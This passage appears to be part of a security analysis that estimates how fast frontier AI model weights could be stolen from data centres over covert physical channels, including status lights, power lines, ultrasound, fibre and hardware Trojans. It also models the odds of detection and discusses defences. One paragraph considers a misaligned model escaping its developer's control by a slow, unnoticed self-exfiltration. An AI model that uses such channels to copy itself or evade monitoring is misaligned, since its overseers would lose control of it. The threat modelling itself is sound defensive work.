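| Receiver | Frames per second | Rate per lamp | Full-size file, 10,000 lamps | Strongly compressed file, 10,000 lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security camera, webcam or Google Glass | 30 | 15 bit/s | 2.6 years | 8 months |
| Nikon D7100 | 60 | 15 bit/s | 2.6 years | 8 months |
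| Samsung Galaxy S6 | 30 to 120 | 15 to 60 bit/s | 8 months at best | 2 months at best |
| GoPro Hero5 | 60 to 240 | 100 to 120 bit/s | 4 months at best | 1 month at best |

At 15 bit/s per lamp, the total is 150 kbit/s. At 1 kbit/s per lamp, it would be 10 Mbit/s, and the full-size file would take 14 days to send. The lamps can blink that fast. Guri and colleagues used a light sensor instead of a camera and received 32 bits from one lamp in 9 milliseconds, or about 3,500 bit/s, with under 5% of the bits wrong.

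But a light sensor measures only total brightness, so it cannot identify which lamps are lit. Guri and colleagues used seven lamps and could distinguish eight brightness levels, one for each possible number of lit lamps. Eight levels carry three bits, whereas seven lamps read separately would carry seven. A sensor facing 10,000 equal lamps could register at most 10,001 levels, or 13.3 bits, and only if it could distinguish 5,000 lit lamps from 5,001. Even at 3,300 levels per second, that would be 44 kbit/s, and sending the full-size file would take nine years.

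Reading separate lamps at 1 kbit/s therefore requires a camera that records at least 2,000 frames per second. Specialised cameras can do this, but they usually record short bursts, and a theft would need about two weeks of continuous video. At one million single-byte pixels per frame, the raw video would total 2.5 petabytes, roughly 1,600 times the size of the stolen file, so the receiver would have to extract the data while filming. Each frame would also collect at most a thirtieth of the light that a camera recording 60 frames per second could, which makes small lamps harder to see from a distance.

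The larger problem is getting 10,000 lamps into view. Servers stand in rows, and a camera in one aisle sees only the racks facing it. If 40 racks face an aisle and each has ten lamps that malware can control, one camera would see 400 lamps. At 15 bit/s each, they would send 6 kbit/s, and the full-size file would take 66 years. Covering 10,000 lamps would take 25 cameras. Each would view the far end of its aisle at a shallow angle, so the lamps there would appear close together or be hidden behind other equipment.

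Many data halls also enclose alternate aisles with panels and doors to separate cold supply air from hot exhaust, which can block the view from outside the aisle. Data halls seldom have windows, so an attacker usually couldn't watch the servers with a telescope or drone outside the building and would need cameras inside.

Some receivers may already be in the building. Guri and colleagues suggest that an attacker could take over a building's security cameras, and *Exfiltration of Data from Air-gapped Networks via Unmodulated LED Status Indicators* (2017) describes a prototype that sends data from a keyboard LED to a network camera. Security cameras would limit the rate to 15 bit/s per LED, and their video compression may erase the flicker of a few pixels. The attacker would also need a way to get the data from the camera network out of the building.

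Fewer than 10,000 infected machines could provide 10,000 lights. A typical network switch has two lights per port, so a 48-port switch has 96, and 105 of them have more than 10,000. Guri and colleagues also note that large server cases can have several drive lights. It is unclear whether malware could control every light on a data-centre switch separately, because the hardware drives some of them directly.

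With enough ordinary cameras to record them, server lights could transmit the heavily compressed file in about eight months. Covering the lights with opaque tape would prevent this but make the equipment harder for staff to check.

### Power draw and heat

Unlike a camera, a meter on a building's main power supply can't record each server separately, because the current for all of them flows through the same few cables and the meter measures only the sum. Ten thousand servers that raise and lower their load together produce a single, very strong signal.

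Suppose a single server's power signal is as strong as the noise in a band 1 hertz wide. Its capacity is then 1 bit/s, and the full-size file would take about 395,000 years to send. If 10,000 servers send the same data in step, the current swings 10,000 times as far. Signal power grows with the square of that swing, so it rises by a factor of 100 million. This increases the capacity to log₂(100,000,001), or 26.6 bit/s, and reduces the transfer time to about 15,000 years.

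A wider band would help more than a stronger signal, but experiments on shared wiring have also been slow. The full-size file would take about 40,000 years to send at the 10 bit/s that PowerHammer reached at a building's main panel. *Your Noise, My Signal* (Shao, Islam and Ren, 2020) instead used the electrical noise that a desktop computer's power supply makes as it rapidly switches current on and off, which removed the need to tap the computer's power cable. Each bit took at least 33 milliseconds, which limited the rate to about 30 bit/s. The full-size file would take about 13,000 years at that rate.

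Switching noise has a definite frequency, so a receiver could in principle tell several power supplies apart. If it could separate 10,000 of them, together they would send 300 kbit/s and finish in 16 months. But tones that change every 33 milliseconds need to be about 30 hertz apart, so 10,000 would span 300 kilohertz, whereas power supplies of the same model switch at similar frequencies. Shao and colleagues suggest blocking the noise with line filters or with uninterruptible power supplies, which most data centres already have in case of power cuts.

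Tapping each server's own cable would keep the signals apart, so the capacities of the cables would add up. Guri and colleagues reached 1 kbit/s on such a cable. At that rate, a thief would have to install 10,000 taps to collect the full-size file in 14 days.

Heat merges in the same way and changes far more slowly. With the 0.0056 hertz of bandwidth estimated for two neighbouring computers and the same 100-million-fold signal, the capacity would be 0.15 bit/s, and the full-size file would take 2.7 million years. A real hall would probably be slower because it contains so much metal and cooling water. HVACKer, a building-scale heat channel that Mirsky and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses an air-conditioning system to send signals into an air-gapped network rather than out of it.

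### The risk of using many machines

Each extra transmitter gives staff another chance to discover the theft. If they notice each infected machine independently with probability q, the chance that they notice none of the N machines is (1 − q)ᴺ.

| Chance of noticing each machine | 10 machines | 100 machines | 1,000 machines | 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
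| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

For an even chance that all 10,000 machines go undetected, q would have to be below about 1 in 14,000. Staff open servers to replace failed parts and investigate machines that run slowly, so keeping the risk that low over the whole theft seems hard.

The formula assumes that discoveries are independent, which fits hidden receivers better than malware. A technician might come across any one receiver by accident, but if identical malware runs on identical servers, a security scan may catch it on all of them or on none. If discovery depended only on that scan, the chance of escape would be 1 − q however many machines the thief used.

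MIRI applies the same arithmetic to inspections. If a share p of the machines carries something illicit and inspectors check n at random, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming the checks never miss one. Ten inspections would have a 99.9% chance of catching a thief who used half the racks in a hall, and about a 10% chance if the thief used 1% of them.

A defender who monitors the radio band also limits how much data the servers can send undetected. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) restates the basic result that a sender who must remain statistically indistinguishable from noise can transmit an amount of data proportional only to the square root of the number of channel uses. Sending ten times as much data therefore takes a hundred times as long, because a defender who listens for longer can average out more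 of the noise.

Arumugam and Bloch (2018), in *Covert Communication over a K-User Multiple-Access Channel*, extended the square-root law to many transmitters with one listener. The transmitters have to share a single limit on detectable disturbance. By their formula, adding transmitters does not increase the total amount of hidden data if they all look alike to the defender and to the thief's receiver. If each transmitter instead had its own channel, the square-root law would let 10,000 of them hide 100 times as much data as one.

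The law applies only if the defender is listening and knows what the normal noise looks like, so it does not protect the weights in an unmonitored hall. Arumugam and Bloch cite work showing that the law can also fail when the channel is uncertain, and the radio noise in a data hall changes with the servers' workload.

Hiding 10,000 receivers at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours beside the racks, and a person with that much access could probably find an easier way to take the weights. Each receiver would have to store only 156 megabytes of the full-size file, but someone would have to collect the devices afterwards. If the receivers relayed their data by radio instead, they would also have to share a radio channel.

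A thief would do better with a few fast transmitters than with thousands of slow ones. Ten servers in different parts of a hall, each sending at BitJabber's 300 kbit/s to its own hidden receiver nearby, would reach 3 Mbit/s if they did not interfere with one another. At that rate, the strongly compressed file would take 12 days to send and the full-size file 48. If each server and its receiver had a 0.1% chance of being discovered, there would be a 99% chance that all ten pairs escaped notice. However, nobody has shown that BitJabber works on even one busy GPU server.

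## What planted hardware changes

Software-only channels are slow mainly because malware can signal only through side effects of a computer's ordinary work. A thief who secretly adds a transmitter or cable to the victim's equipment avoids this restriction, and some of these links are thousands of times faster.

Planted hardware can send data over power lines much faster than malware can by using the computer's own processor. PowerHammer, which signalled by varying a processor's workload, reached 1 kbit/s. A power-line modem, which people use at home to extend a network through the wall sockets, generates its own signal and sends it over the same kind of wiring. *PowerMan* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2018) tested $30 modems in a data centre as a possible backup network for managing servers. The modems used frequencies from 2 to 86 megahertz, a band about 3,500 times as wide as PowerHammer's.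 The manufacturer advertised 1,000 Mbit/s, but the modems never exceeded 50 Mbit/s in the tests. At 50 Mbit/s, the full-size file would take 2.9 days to send.

Adding modems did not raise the total data rate. No more than six could join one network, and in one test five modems sending to a sixth delivered a combined 33.5 Mbit/s, compared with 48 Mbit/s for a single pair. The modems in these tests shared one power strip, so transfers across a whole building would probably be slower. Chen and colleagues use filters to stop the signals from passing between parts of the power network.

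MIRI's survey lists data rates for several kinds of purpose-built link. The table gives the main rates, along with those from the power-line test and an experiment on a steel pipe, and shows how long it would take to send Kimi K3's weights over each link.

| Link | Rate | Basis | Full-size file (1.56 TB) | Strongly compressed (403 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound along a steel pipe | 10 kbit/s | laboratory test | 40 years | 10 years |
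| Ultrasound in air, 6 m | 180 kbit/s | laboratory test | 2.2 years | 207 days |
| Ultrasound in air, 0.7 m | 800 kbit/s | laboratory test | 181 days | 47 days |
| Electrical signal in cooling water | 1.5 Mbit/s | estimate | 96 days | 25 days |
| Ultrasound through steel, water and steel | 4 Mbit/s | laboratory test | 36 days | 9 days |
| Ultrasound through 63.5 mm of steel | 17.37 Mbit/s | laboratory test | 8 days | 2 days |
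| Power-line modem | 50 Mbit/s | data-centre test | 2.9 days | 18 hours |
| Optical fibre | 10 Gbit/s | ordinary link speed | 21 minutes | 5 minutes |

### Sound in air and metal

Both rates for sound in air come from *Indoor Airborne Ultrasonic Wireless Communication Using OFDM Methods* (Jiang and Wright, 2017). Jiang and Wright wanted an indoor alternative to radio that would be hard to intercept from outside the room. A commercial transducer, which converts electrical signals to sound and back, sent 180 kbit/s over 6 metres. A prototype that worked at higher frequencies sent 800 kbit/s over 0.7 metres, but its rate fell to 200 kbit/s at 1.2 metres because air strongly absorbs high-frequency sound.

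Jiang and Wright aligned the transducers with a laser, in a laboratory with no detectable ultrasonic noise. Each transmission lasted about a tenth of a second, because the signal generator had too little memory for a longer one. Ten transmissions at the top rate carried 720,000 bits without an error, but the full-size file is 17 million times larger. Timing differences between the sender and receiver built up during each transmission. Correcting them reduced the useful rate from 800 to 720 kbit/s, at which the full-size file would take 201 days.

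An ultrasonic link would be much harder to use in a data hall. MIRI estimates that a single metal panel weakens airborne ultrasound by about 88 dB, a factor of more than 600 million. The transducers would therefore need a clear path through open air, where an inspector could see them.

Sound travels much better through solid metal. The review *Through-Metal-Wall Power Delivery and Data Transmission for Enclosed Sensors* confirms the 17.37 Mbit/s figure, which comes from a group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The group fixed a pair of small transducers directly opposite each other on the two sides of a steel wall to carry data, and a second pair delivered 50 watts through the same steel. *Mechanical Strain, Temperature, and Misalignment Effects on Data Communication* notes that these links have to resonate to be efficient, so a pair that works well in a laboratory may need adjusting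 elsewhere.

Sending sound along a structure is harder than sending it straight through a plate, because echoes from joints and edges blur the signal. The review describes a system that sends data through the corner posts of steel shipping containers at 360 bit/s. The full-size file would take 1,100 years at that rate, but the designers wanted a cheap system for short messages, so the posts could probably carry much more. *Software-Defined Ultrasonic Communication System With OFDM for Secure Video Monitoring* reports 1,074 kbit/s through an aluminium bar, a rate at which the full-size file would take 135 days.

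The closest test to a real cooling pipe is in Argonne National Laboratory's *Transmission of Information by Acoustic Communication along Metal Pathways in Nuclear Facilities* (2019), which investigates sending data along the pipes that pass through a reactor's containment walls. These walls are thick concrete and block radio. The researchers sent a 90-kilobyte image along a straight stainless steel pipe about 1.8 metres long at 10 kbit/s, with fewer than one bit in a thousand wrong. When they welded in a right-angled bend, the signal became badly distorted, most likely because the welds reflected and scattered it. They concluded that 100 kbit/s was possible "in principle" with a method that compensates for this distortion. Even at that rate, the full-size file would take four years to send.

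Data rates on similar channels can also vary widely with the equipment. The 4 Mbit/s result in the table is for two steel walls with about 9 cm of water between them. MIRI cites another experiment with two steel plates and 10 cm of fluid that reached 19.2 kbit/s, about 200 times less.

### Cooling water and optical fibre

MIRI calculates that electrical signals in cooling water could carry 1.5 Mbit/s, but no experiment supports this figure. MIRI assumes a 2-metre column of treated coolant, which conducts electricity weakly, with 100 kilohertz of bandwidth and a signal of 10 millivolts against about 0.2 millivolts of thermal noise, a ratio of 34 dB. By the Shannon–Hartley theorem, these values give 1.1 Mbit/s rather than 1.5 Mbit/s.

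The bandwidth also looks too high. The column's resistance is about 20 million ohms, so even a little stray capacitance to nearby metal smooths out fast signals. A 100-kilohertz bandwidth would require a capacitance of about 0.08 picofarads, but a 2-metre hose near grounded metal probably has tens of picofarads. At a hundredth of the bandwidth, the same method gives about 18 kbit/s, and the full-size file would take 22 years. MIRI describes its figure as an unverified order-of-magnitude estimate and warns that higher capacitance would reduce it.

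Unlike the other channels, optical fibre has a well-established speed. A 10 Gbit/s link is ordinary networking equipment and would carry the full-size file in 21 minutes. It is uncertain whether a thief could install a fibre without anyone noticing. MIRI's proposed defences take into account cables hidden in coolant lines and tunnels dug under the building to reach the servers from below.

MIRI points out that a thief with altered optical equipment could send extra data over an approved fibre link, at a wavelength the monitor doesn't measure or through small changes in the light's timing or polarization. A fibre can also act as a microphone, since vibration slightly changes the light inside it. Commercial instruments based on this effect can pick up vibrations of up to 50 kilohertz, and MIRI expects that optimized hardware could reach megabits per second. If a transmitter touching the fibre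 gave the 55 dB signal that MIRI's figures imply, the capacity would be about 0.9 Mbit/s. Sending the full-size file would then take 158 days, far longer than over an ordinary fibre data link.

### A hardware Trojan that leaked model weights

In October 2025, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues at Sorbonne University used a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuits, to leak the weights of real AI models. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* describes the attack, which targets small devices that run an AI model and communicate over Wi-Fi. The chip's designer or manufacturer could insert the Trojan before the victim receives the device.

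Wi-Fi sends data in short packages called frames. Each frame starts with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver synchronize. The Trojan slightly changes this pattern to encode one byte of the weights. The intended receiver still reads the frame normally, while a thief's receiver anywhere within Wi-Fi range extracts the extra byte. A full-length frame and its acknowledgement take about 322 microseconds, so the channel carries about 3,105 bytes per second, or 24.8 kbit/s.

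The researchers leaked four models, one of which, LeNet-5, had two versions. With a strong signal (30 dB), one copy of each was enough to match the original model's accuracy. At 20 dB, about 7 bits in 10,000 arrived wrong, and most of the models became much less accurate. The receiver then had to collect several copies of the weights and take a majority vote on each bit. Three copies were enough for the larger version of LeNet-5, and nine restored the original accuracy of every model.

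| Model | Purpose | Size | Time for one copy | Time at 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 8-bit | reading handwritten digits | 61 KB | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| LeNet-5, 32-bit | reading handwritten digits | 247 KB | 79 seconds | 4 minutes |
| YOLO11n | detecting objects | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes | up to 8.4 hours |
| Gesture network | recognizing hand and arm gestures | 17 MB | 1.5 hours | up to 14 hours |
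| MobileNetV3-Large | classifying images | 21.9 MB | 2 hours | up to 18 hours |

The experiment used real radio hardware, but not a complete AI device. The circuit board had no room for an AI accelerator, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. The accuracy result for YOLO11n is also weak evidence, because it comes from a dataset of only eight images.

Kimi K3's full-size file is about 71,000 times larger than MobileNetV3-Large. At the Trojan's rate, sending it once would take 16 years. The strongly compressed file would take 4.1 years and the 35 GB file 130 days. Sending nine copies of the full-size file to correct errors would take 143 years, but at an error rate of 7 in 10,000, a perfect error-correcting code would lengthen a single transfer by less than 1%.

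The Trojan is slow because it has to hide stolen data inside legitimate traffic. Each frame carries up to 1,500 bytes of ordinary data and only one stolen byte. If the thief could use the whole frame, the same Wi-Fi link would send the full-size file in about four days. The slow channel is practical on a small device because the model is small and the radio is on for ordinary use.

An air-gapped cluster has no such traffic, because its servers have no reason to use Wi-Fi. A thief could plant a radio in one of them, but then any transmission would be suspicious. The Trojan also reads weights from the memory of a single chip, while a model the size of K3 is spread over many GPUs. The experiment shows that altered chips can leak weights, but a thief would still need a separate way to get the data from a cluster's GPUs out of the building.

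The same group has since trained a small neural network to recognize four kinds of hidden Wi-Fi channel, including this one (Abdelazim, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, *AI-Enabled Covert Channel Detection in RF Receiver Architectures*, 2026). It was more than 97% accurate when the signal was above 20 dB. However, Barbaza and colleagues warn that such a detector becomes unreliable against kinds of channel missing from its training data.

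### Where physics still sets the limit

Some physical channels stay slow even with planted hardware. Magnetic fields pass through metal only at low frequencies, whatever produces them. MIRI cites purpose-built coils that sent 100 bit/s through 1 mm of aluminium, and at that rate the full-size file would take about 4,000 years to send. A planted heater would also be slow.

Shielding can still slow a planted radio. A typical Wi-Fi transmitter emits about 0.1 watts, roughly 670,000 times as much as a server that just meets the US emission limit discussed earlier. With the same antenna 3 metres away, and only thermal noise in a 25-megahertz band, the signal would be 100 million times as strong as the noise. The channel capacity would be 664 Mbit/s, enough to send the full-size file in about five hours. An enclosure that weakened the signal by 100 dB would reduce the capacity to about 360 kbit/s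 and lengthen the transfer to 13 months.

Shielding of that quality is hard to achieve around AI racks because they need openings for power, cooling and data. An optical fibre run through one of these openings bypasses the shield. Physical limits therefore give no useful protection against theft over fibre or good electrical cables, and the weights are safe only if the thief cannot install the link or cannot connect it to a machine that can read them.

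### Keeping the device from being found

A thief who uses only software has to hide a signal among a computer's normal emissions, while one who plants hardware has to hide an object that someone can find even when it isn't transmitting. If the hardware sends data through a hidden fibre, a defender who listens for radio or sound would not detect it, because the data travels as light and almost none escapes. Secrecy then depends mainly on nobody finding the device.

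One way to get a device into a guarded building is to put it in equipment before delivery. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in shipments of AI servers they suspected were going to China illegally. According to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025), some trackers were the size of a smartphone and others much smaller. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, adds that agents sometimes put them inside the servers themselves. This shows that a government can reach the inside of AI servers before the buyer does, but not that a device could read and send weights unnoticed, since a tracker only has to report its position.

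Buyers also can't always be sure which chips they have received. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. A counterfeit chip doesn't necessarily contain a spying device, but it has passed through a supply chain that should have stopped it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists hardware, firmware and supply chains among the gaps in current standards.

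*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for defending AI systems against the most capable states. Its first version concentrates on measures that need years of planning, including hardware procurement and facility construction. According to MIRI, the standard calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests of components.

These checks work best when inspectors have a sample they know to be clean, but there may be none if the manufacturer altered every chip. The Wi-Fi Trojan added only about 1% to the logic used on its test chip, and Barbaza and colleagues consider it hard to find by taking a chip apart. MIRI is unsure whether inspectors or the people hiding hardware have the advantage when inspectors can destroy equipment to examine it.

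A planted transmitter or fibre should be easier to find than a change inside a chip, because it needs an antenna, a transducer or a physical path out of the server. Someone with enough access to install one might also be able to carry out a storage drive. A factory implant avoids the installation visit, but it may have to stay hidden for months or years before the model it is meant to steal exists. Over a fast link, the 21 minutes of transmission could be a very small part of the time it is at risk of discovery.

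## How long a thief can afford to wait

At its best laboratory rate, BitJabber would need 16 months to send the full-size file and four months to send the strongly compressed one. A theft is practical only if the copy arrives complete, nobody discovers the theft before it finishes, the model is still worth having when it arrives, and the thief had no easier way to get it.

### How fast a stolen model loses its value

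A stolen model competes with models that anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the best open-weight model as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on a combined benchmark index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

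Other measurements give longer lags. Edwards and Emberson (2026) base the estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* on an index from the research group Epoch AI. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a slightly shorter gap, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

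| Measurement | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, overall index | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, overall index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

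If these lags persist, a free model will match today's best public model in three to ten months. A 16-month transfer of the full-size file would therefore give the thief a weaker model than one he could download for free. This is true even for a Chinese thief who could use only Chinese models, which according to Epoch AI have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by 14 months at most.

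The case is less clear for the strongly compressed file, which would take 124 days to steal. That is a month too long by Raschka's measure, but would leave two to three months of use by Barry's. The thief would spend part of that time retraining the copy, and a free model would match it sooner if it lost any skill in compression.

Private benchmarks may be a better guide than public ones to how long a stolen model stays useful. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions sometimes end up in training data, so an open model can catch up on a public benchmark before it catches up in ordinary work.

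### Models that may keep their value longer

All these lags start from the day a closed model became public. A thief inside the developer's cluster could start earlier, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. If a lab kept a model private for six months before release, a thief who began copying it at the start of that period would have six more months before an equally capable free model appeared.

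But withholding a model does not stop others from catching up. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattack tools without human help, to give trusted defenders a head start. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was also good at building such tools. If Mythos Preview was as large as K3, a thief who had started sending it in April at BitJabber's best rate would have had about a third of the full-size file by then.

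Some thieves might want a model without safeguards. Someone who holds the weights can skip the filters a company runs around its model and retrain it to stop refusing requests. But open models already meet much of this demand. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attacks. None of those techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. The earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. For these thieves, a model would have to be considerably more capable than the open ones to be worth stealing.

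Specialised models are more likely to keep their value. If an organisation trains a model on secret data, general progress in open models does not reveal those data, and there may be no free equivalent for years. Such a model may also be quicker to steal. If the thief already has the base model and the secret part is a low-rank adapter of about 54 GB, sending the adapter at BitJabber's best rate would take 17 days.

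An attacker can also use stolen weights to search automatically for inputs that get past the original model's safeguards, without sending the victim any queries. This advantage lasts as long as the victim keeps the model in service, regardless of which other models are available to download.

The comparison with free downloads hardly matters for a misaligned model that tries to escape its developer's control. A better open model would not have the same goals, so it would be no substitute for a copy of the misaligned model's own weights. The misaligned model might accept a transfer that took several years, as long as nobody noticed it.

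### What each deadline requires

Dividing each file by a deadline gives the average rate a channel has to sustain. The 200-day row is close to the cybersecurity lag.

| Deadline | Full-size file (1.56 TB) | Strongly compressed (403 GB) | Speculative minimum (35 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 144 Mbit/s | 37 Mbit/s | 3.2 Mbit/s |
| 7 days | 21 Mbit/s | 5.3 Mbit/s | 463 kbit/s |
| 30 days | 4.8 Mbit/s | 1.2 Mbit/s | 108 kbit/s |
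| 90 days | 1.6 Mbit/s | 414 kbit/s | 36 kbit/s |
| 200 days | 722 kbit/s | 186 kbit/s | 16 kbit/s |

At 300 kbit/s, BitJabber is five times too slow to send the full-size file by the 90-day deadline, but only 1.4 times too slow for the strongly compressed file. TEMPEST-LoRa, at 21.6 kbit/s, could meet the 200-day deadline only for the speculative minimum. Both figures are rates for useful data, after error correction and pauses.

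A stolen copy is also worth little if it arrives on the day an equally capable free model appears, so the thief has to finish well before then. To get 45 days of use out of a 90-day lead, the thief would need a channel that carries the strongly compressed file at 828 kbit/s.

### The daily risk of discovery

Brown and colleagues model discovery with a fixed probability p that the defender notices the theft on any given day. The thief succeeds by staying unnoticed every day until the last bit arrives:

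chance of success = (1 − p)^days

They set p at 0.1% for theft over a network, assuming attackers would keep their activity low enough, and call the value "highly situational". No one has measured p for a covert physical channel. The table uses three values of p.

| Transfer | Days | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size file, BitJabber at 300 kbit/s | 481 | 95% | 62% | 0.8% |
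| Strongly compressed, BitJabber at 300 kbit/s | 124 | 99% | 88% | 29% |
| Strongly compressed, BitJabber through a wall at 100 kbit/s | 373 | 96% | 69% | 2% |
| Strongly compressed, TEMPEST-LoRa | 1,725 | 84% | 18% | practically zero |
| Speculative minimum, BitJabber at 300 kbit/s | 11 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the risk of detection is 0.1% a day, a thief has an even chance of lasting 693 days. If it is 1% a day, that falls to 69 days. Compression helps most when the daily risk is high. Shrinking the file by a factor of 3.9 raises the chance of success from 62% to 88% at the lower risk, and from under 1% to 29% at the higher one.

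Brown and colleagues treat p as constant, which is a strong simplification because, as they acknowledge, a more active attacker may be easier to detect. If doubling the rate doubled the daily risk, the thief would face twice the risk for half as long, and the overall chance of success would be about the same at any speed. If the risk grew faster than the rate, a slower transfer would be safer. For a covert physical channel, the safest rate depends on how the defender might find it. A hidden receiver is as easy to find at 1 kbit/s as at 300 kbit/s, so a thief worried about searches has reason to transfer the weights quickly. One worried about radio monitoring has reason to keep the signal weak and accept a lower rate.

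Searches also happen on particular days. Suppose inspectors sweep a hall every 90 days and each sweep has a 30% chance of finding a hidden receiver, which averages about 0.4% a day. A thief who starts just after a sweep and needs 85 days faces no sweep, but the formula gives only a 71% chance of success. With the same starting point, a 124-day transfer spans one sweep and has a 70% chance of success, while a 481-day transfer spans five and has a 17% chance.

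Uncertainty about p raises the estimated chance that a long transfer succeeds. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Using the average, about 0.5%, in the formula gives a 481-day theft a 9% chance of success. The correct figure is 48%, the average of the chances for the two values of p (95% and 0.8%). A defender who doesn't know how good the monitoring is should therefore not be reassured by a calculation that uses the average p.

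Compressing the model carries its own risk, which the formula leaves out. The method Brown and colleagues tested has to run a large clustering calculation on the victim's servers, and they say the defender might notice the computation or the storage it needs. They suggest an attacker could work through the weights in pieces to use fewer resources at once.

If a theft is discovered after the last bit has arrived, it is too late to stop it, but the discovery may still make the stolen model less valuable. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit mark in one layer of a model, enough to record when and where a copy originated, and could still read it after further training. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. A company that planned to sell access to a stolen model would have more to fear from such a mark than an intelligence service that used the model in secret.

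*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* classifies thefts by speed. A fast theft is over before people can react. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, so staff may detect and stop it. A slow one takes months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value. A planted optical fibre would be fast, sending the full-size file in 21 minutes, and a power-line modem would be intermediate, taking 2.9 days. With one machine transmitting, every software-only channel is slow for both the full-size file and the strongly compressed one.

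The intermediate range is dangerous for a thief only if something alerts the staff. Staff at many data centres monitor network traffic closely, but if they never check the power wiring or radio spectrum, they might miss a transfer that takes several days as easily as one that takes several minutes.

### Whether part of a model is worth anything

If a partial copy had some value, a thief caught partway through would lose less. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one, which is plausible for a file sent from beginning to end. Each layer of a model works on the output of the one before, so the first half of the layers can't produce sensible text alone.

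Smaller gaps might be tolerable. K3 uses 1,472 experts for each token, so if a random 1% of the experts were missing, the average token would need about 15 of the missing ones, and only one token in 2.6 million would have all its experts. But the routing network could pick the next-best expert, and retraining could repair some of the damage. It is unclear how much damage would remain.

An incomplete transfer would probably still be worth something to the thief if the weights were sent in the right order. The compression method described by Brown and colleagues stores a rough version of the weights and then one or more rounds of corrections. If the rough version of the whole model arrived first, an interruption halfway would leave a complete but poor copy. In their tests of Qwen2-1.5B, halving the storage from 1.15 to 0.58 bits per parameter lowered the MMLU score by only 6.5 points. However,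 they made those two copies separately, and the smaller one had a much worse loss on web text.

The model may also change before a long transfer finishes. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5.1 surpassed Fable 5 after only 84 days. If the victim deletes the old version, malware can continue only from its own copy, which means hiding hundreds of gigabytes on a monitored system.

A defender could also change the weights deliberately. Brown and colleagues tested a defence that regularly multiplies pairs of matrices in the model by factors that cancel out. The model's answers stay the same, but pieces copied at different times no longer fit together. However, the product of each pair never changes, so a thief can use it to convert the pieces to a common form. Brown and colleagues converted one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B this way, inserted it into a smaller model, and made it usable with only tens of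 training steps. Restoring all the layers at once was much harder. The test did not show that one recovered layer makes a weak model much stronger.

### Networks, distillation and drives

A covert channel that meets its deadline is still impractical if another route is quicker and no riskier. For theft over a network, Brown and colleagues assume that an attacker controls up to 200,000 accounts and can hide stolen data in a tenth of the output those accounts receive. The rate of theft then depends mostly on the kind of output the service produces.

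| Route | Rate | Full-size file | Strongly compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive carried out within an hour | 3.5 Gbit/s for the full-size file | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Network, with video output | 2.1 Gbit/s | 1.6 hours | 25 minutes |
| Network, with text, images and voice | 56 Mbit/s | 2.6 days | 16 hours |
| Network, with text and images | 2.8 Mbit/s | 51 days | 13 days |
| Network, text only | 56 kbit/s | 7.1 years | 1.8 years |
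| BitJabber, point-blank | 300 kbit/s | 481 days | 124 days |

BitJabber is faster only than the text-only service, and 200,000 accounts is the most that Brown and colleagues think could escape notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a defence that checks a service's answers by regenerating a sample of them. It would lengthen the theft of a 1 TB model over the network from about a day to more than 200 days. That is at most 463 kbit/s, still somewhat faster than BitJabber. The limit assumes an extremely capable attacker, so a real one would probably be slower. None of these network rates is available if the model is air-gapped.

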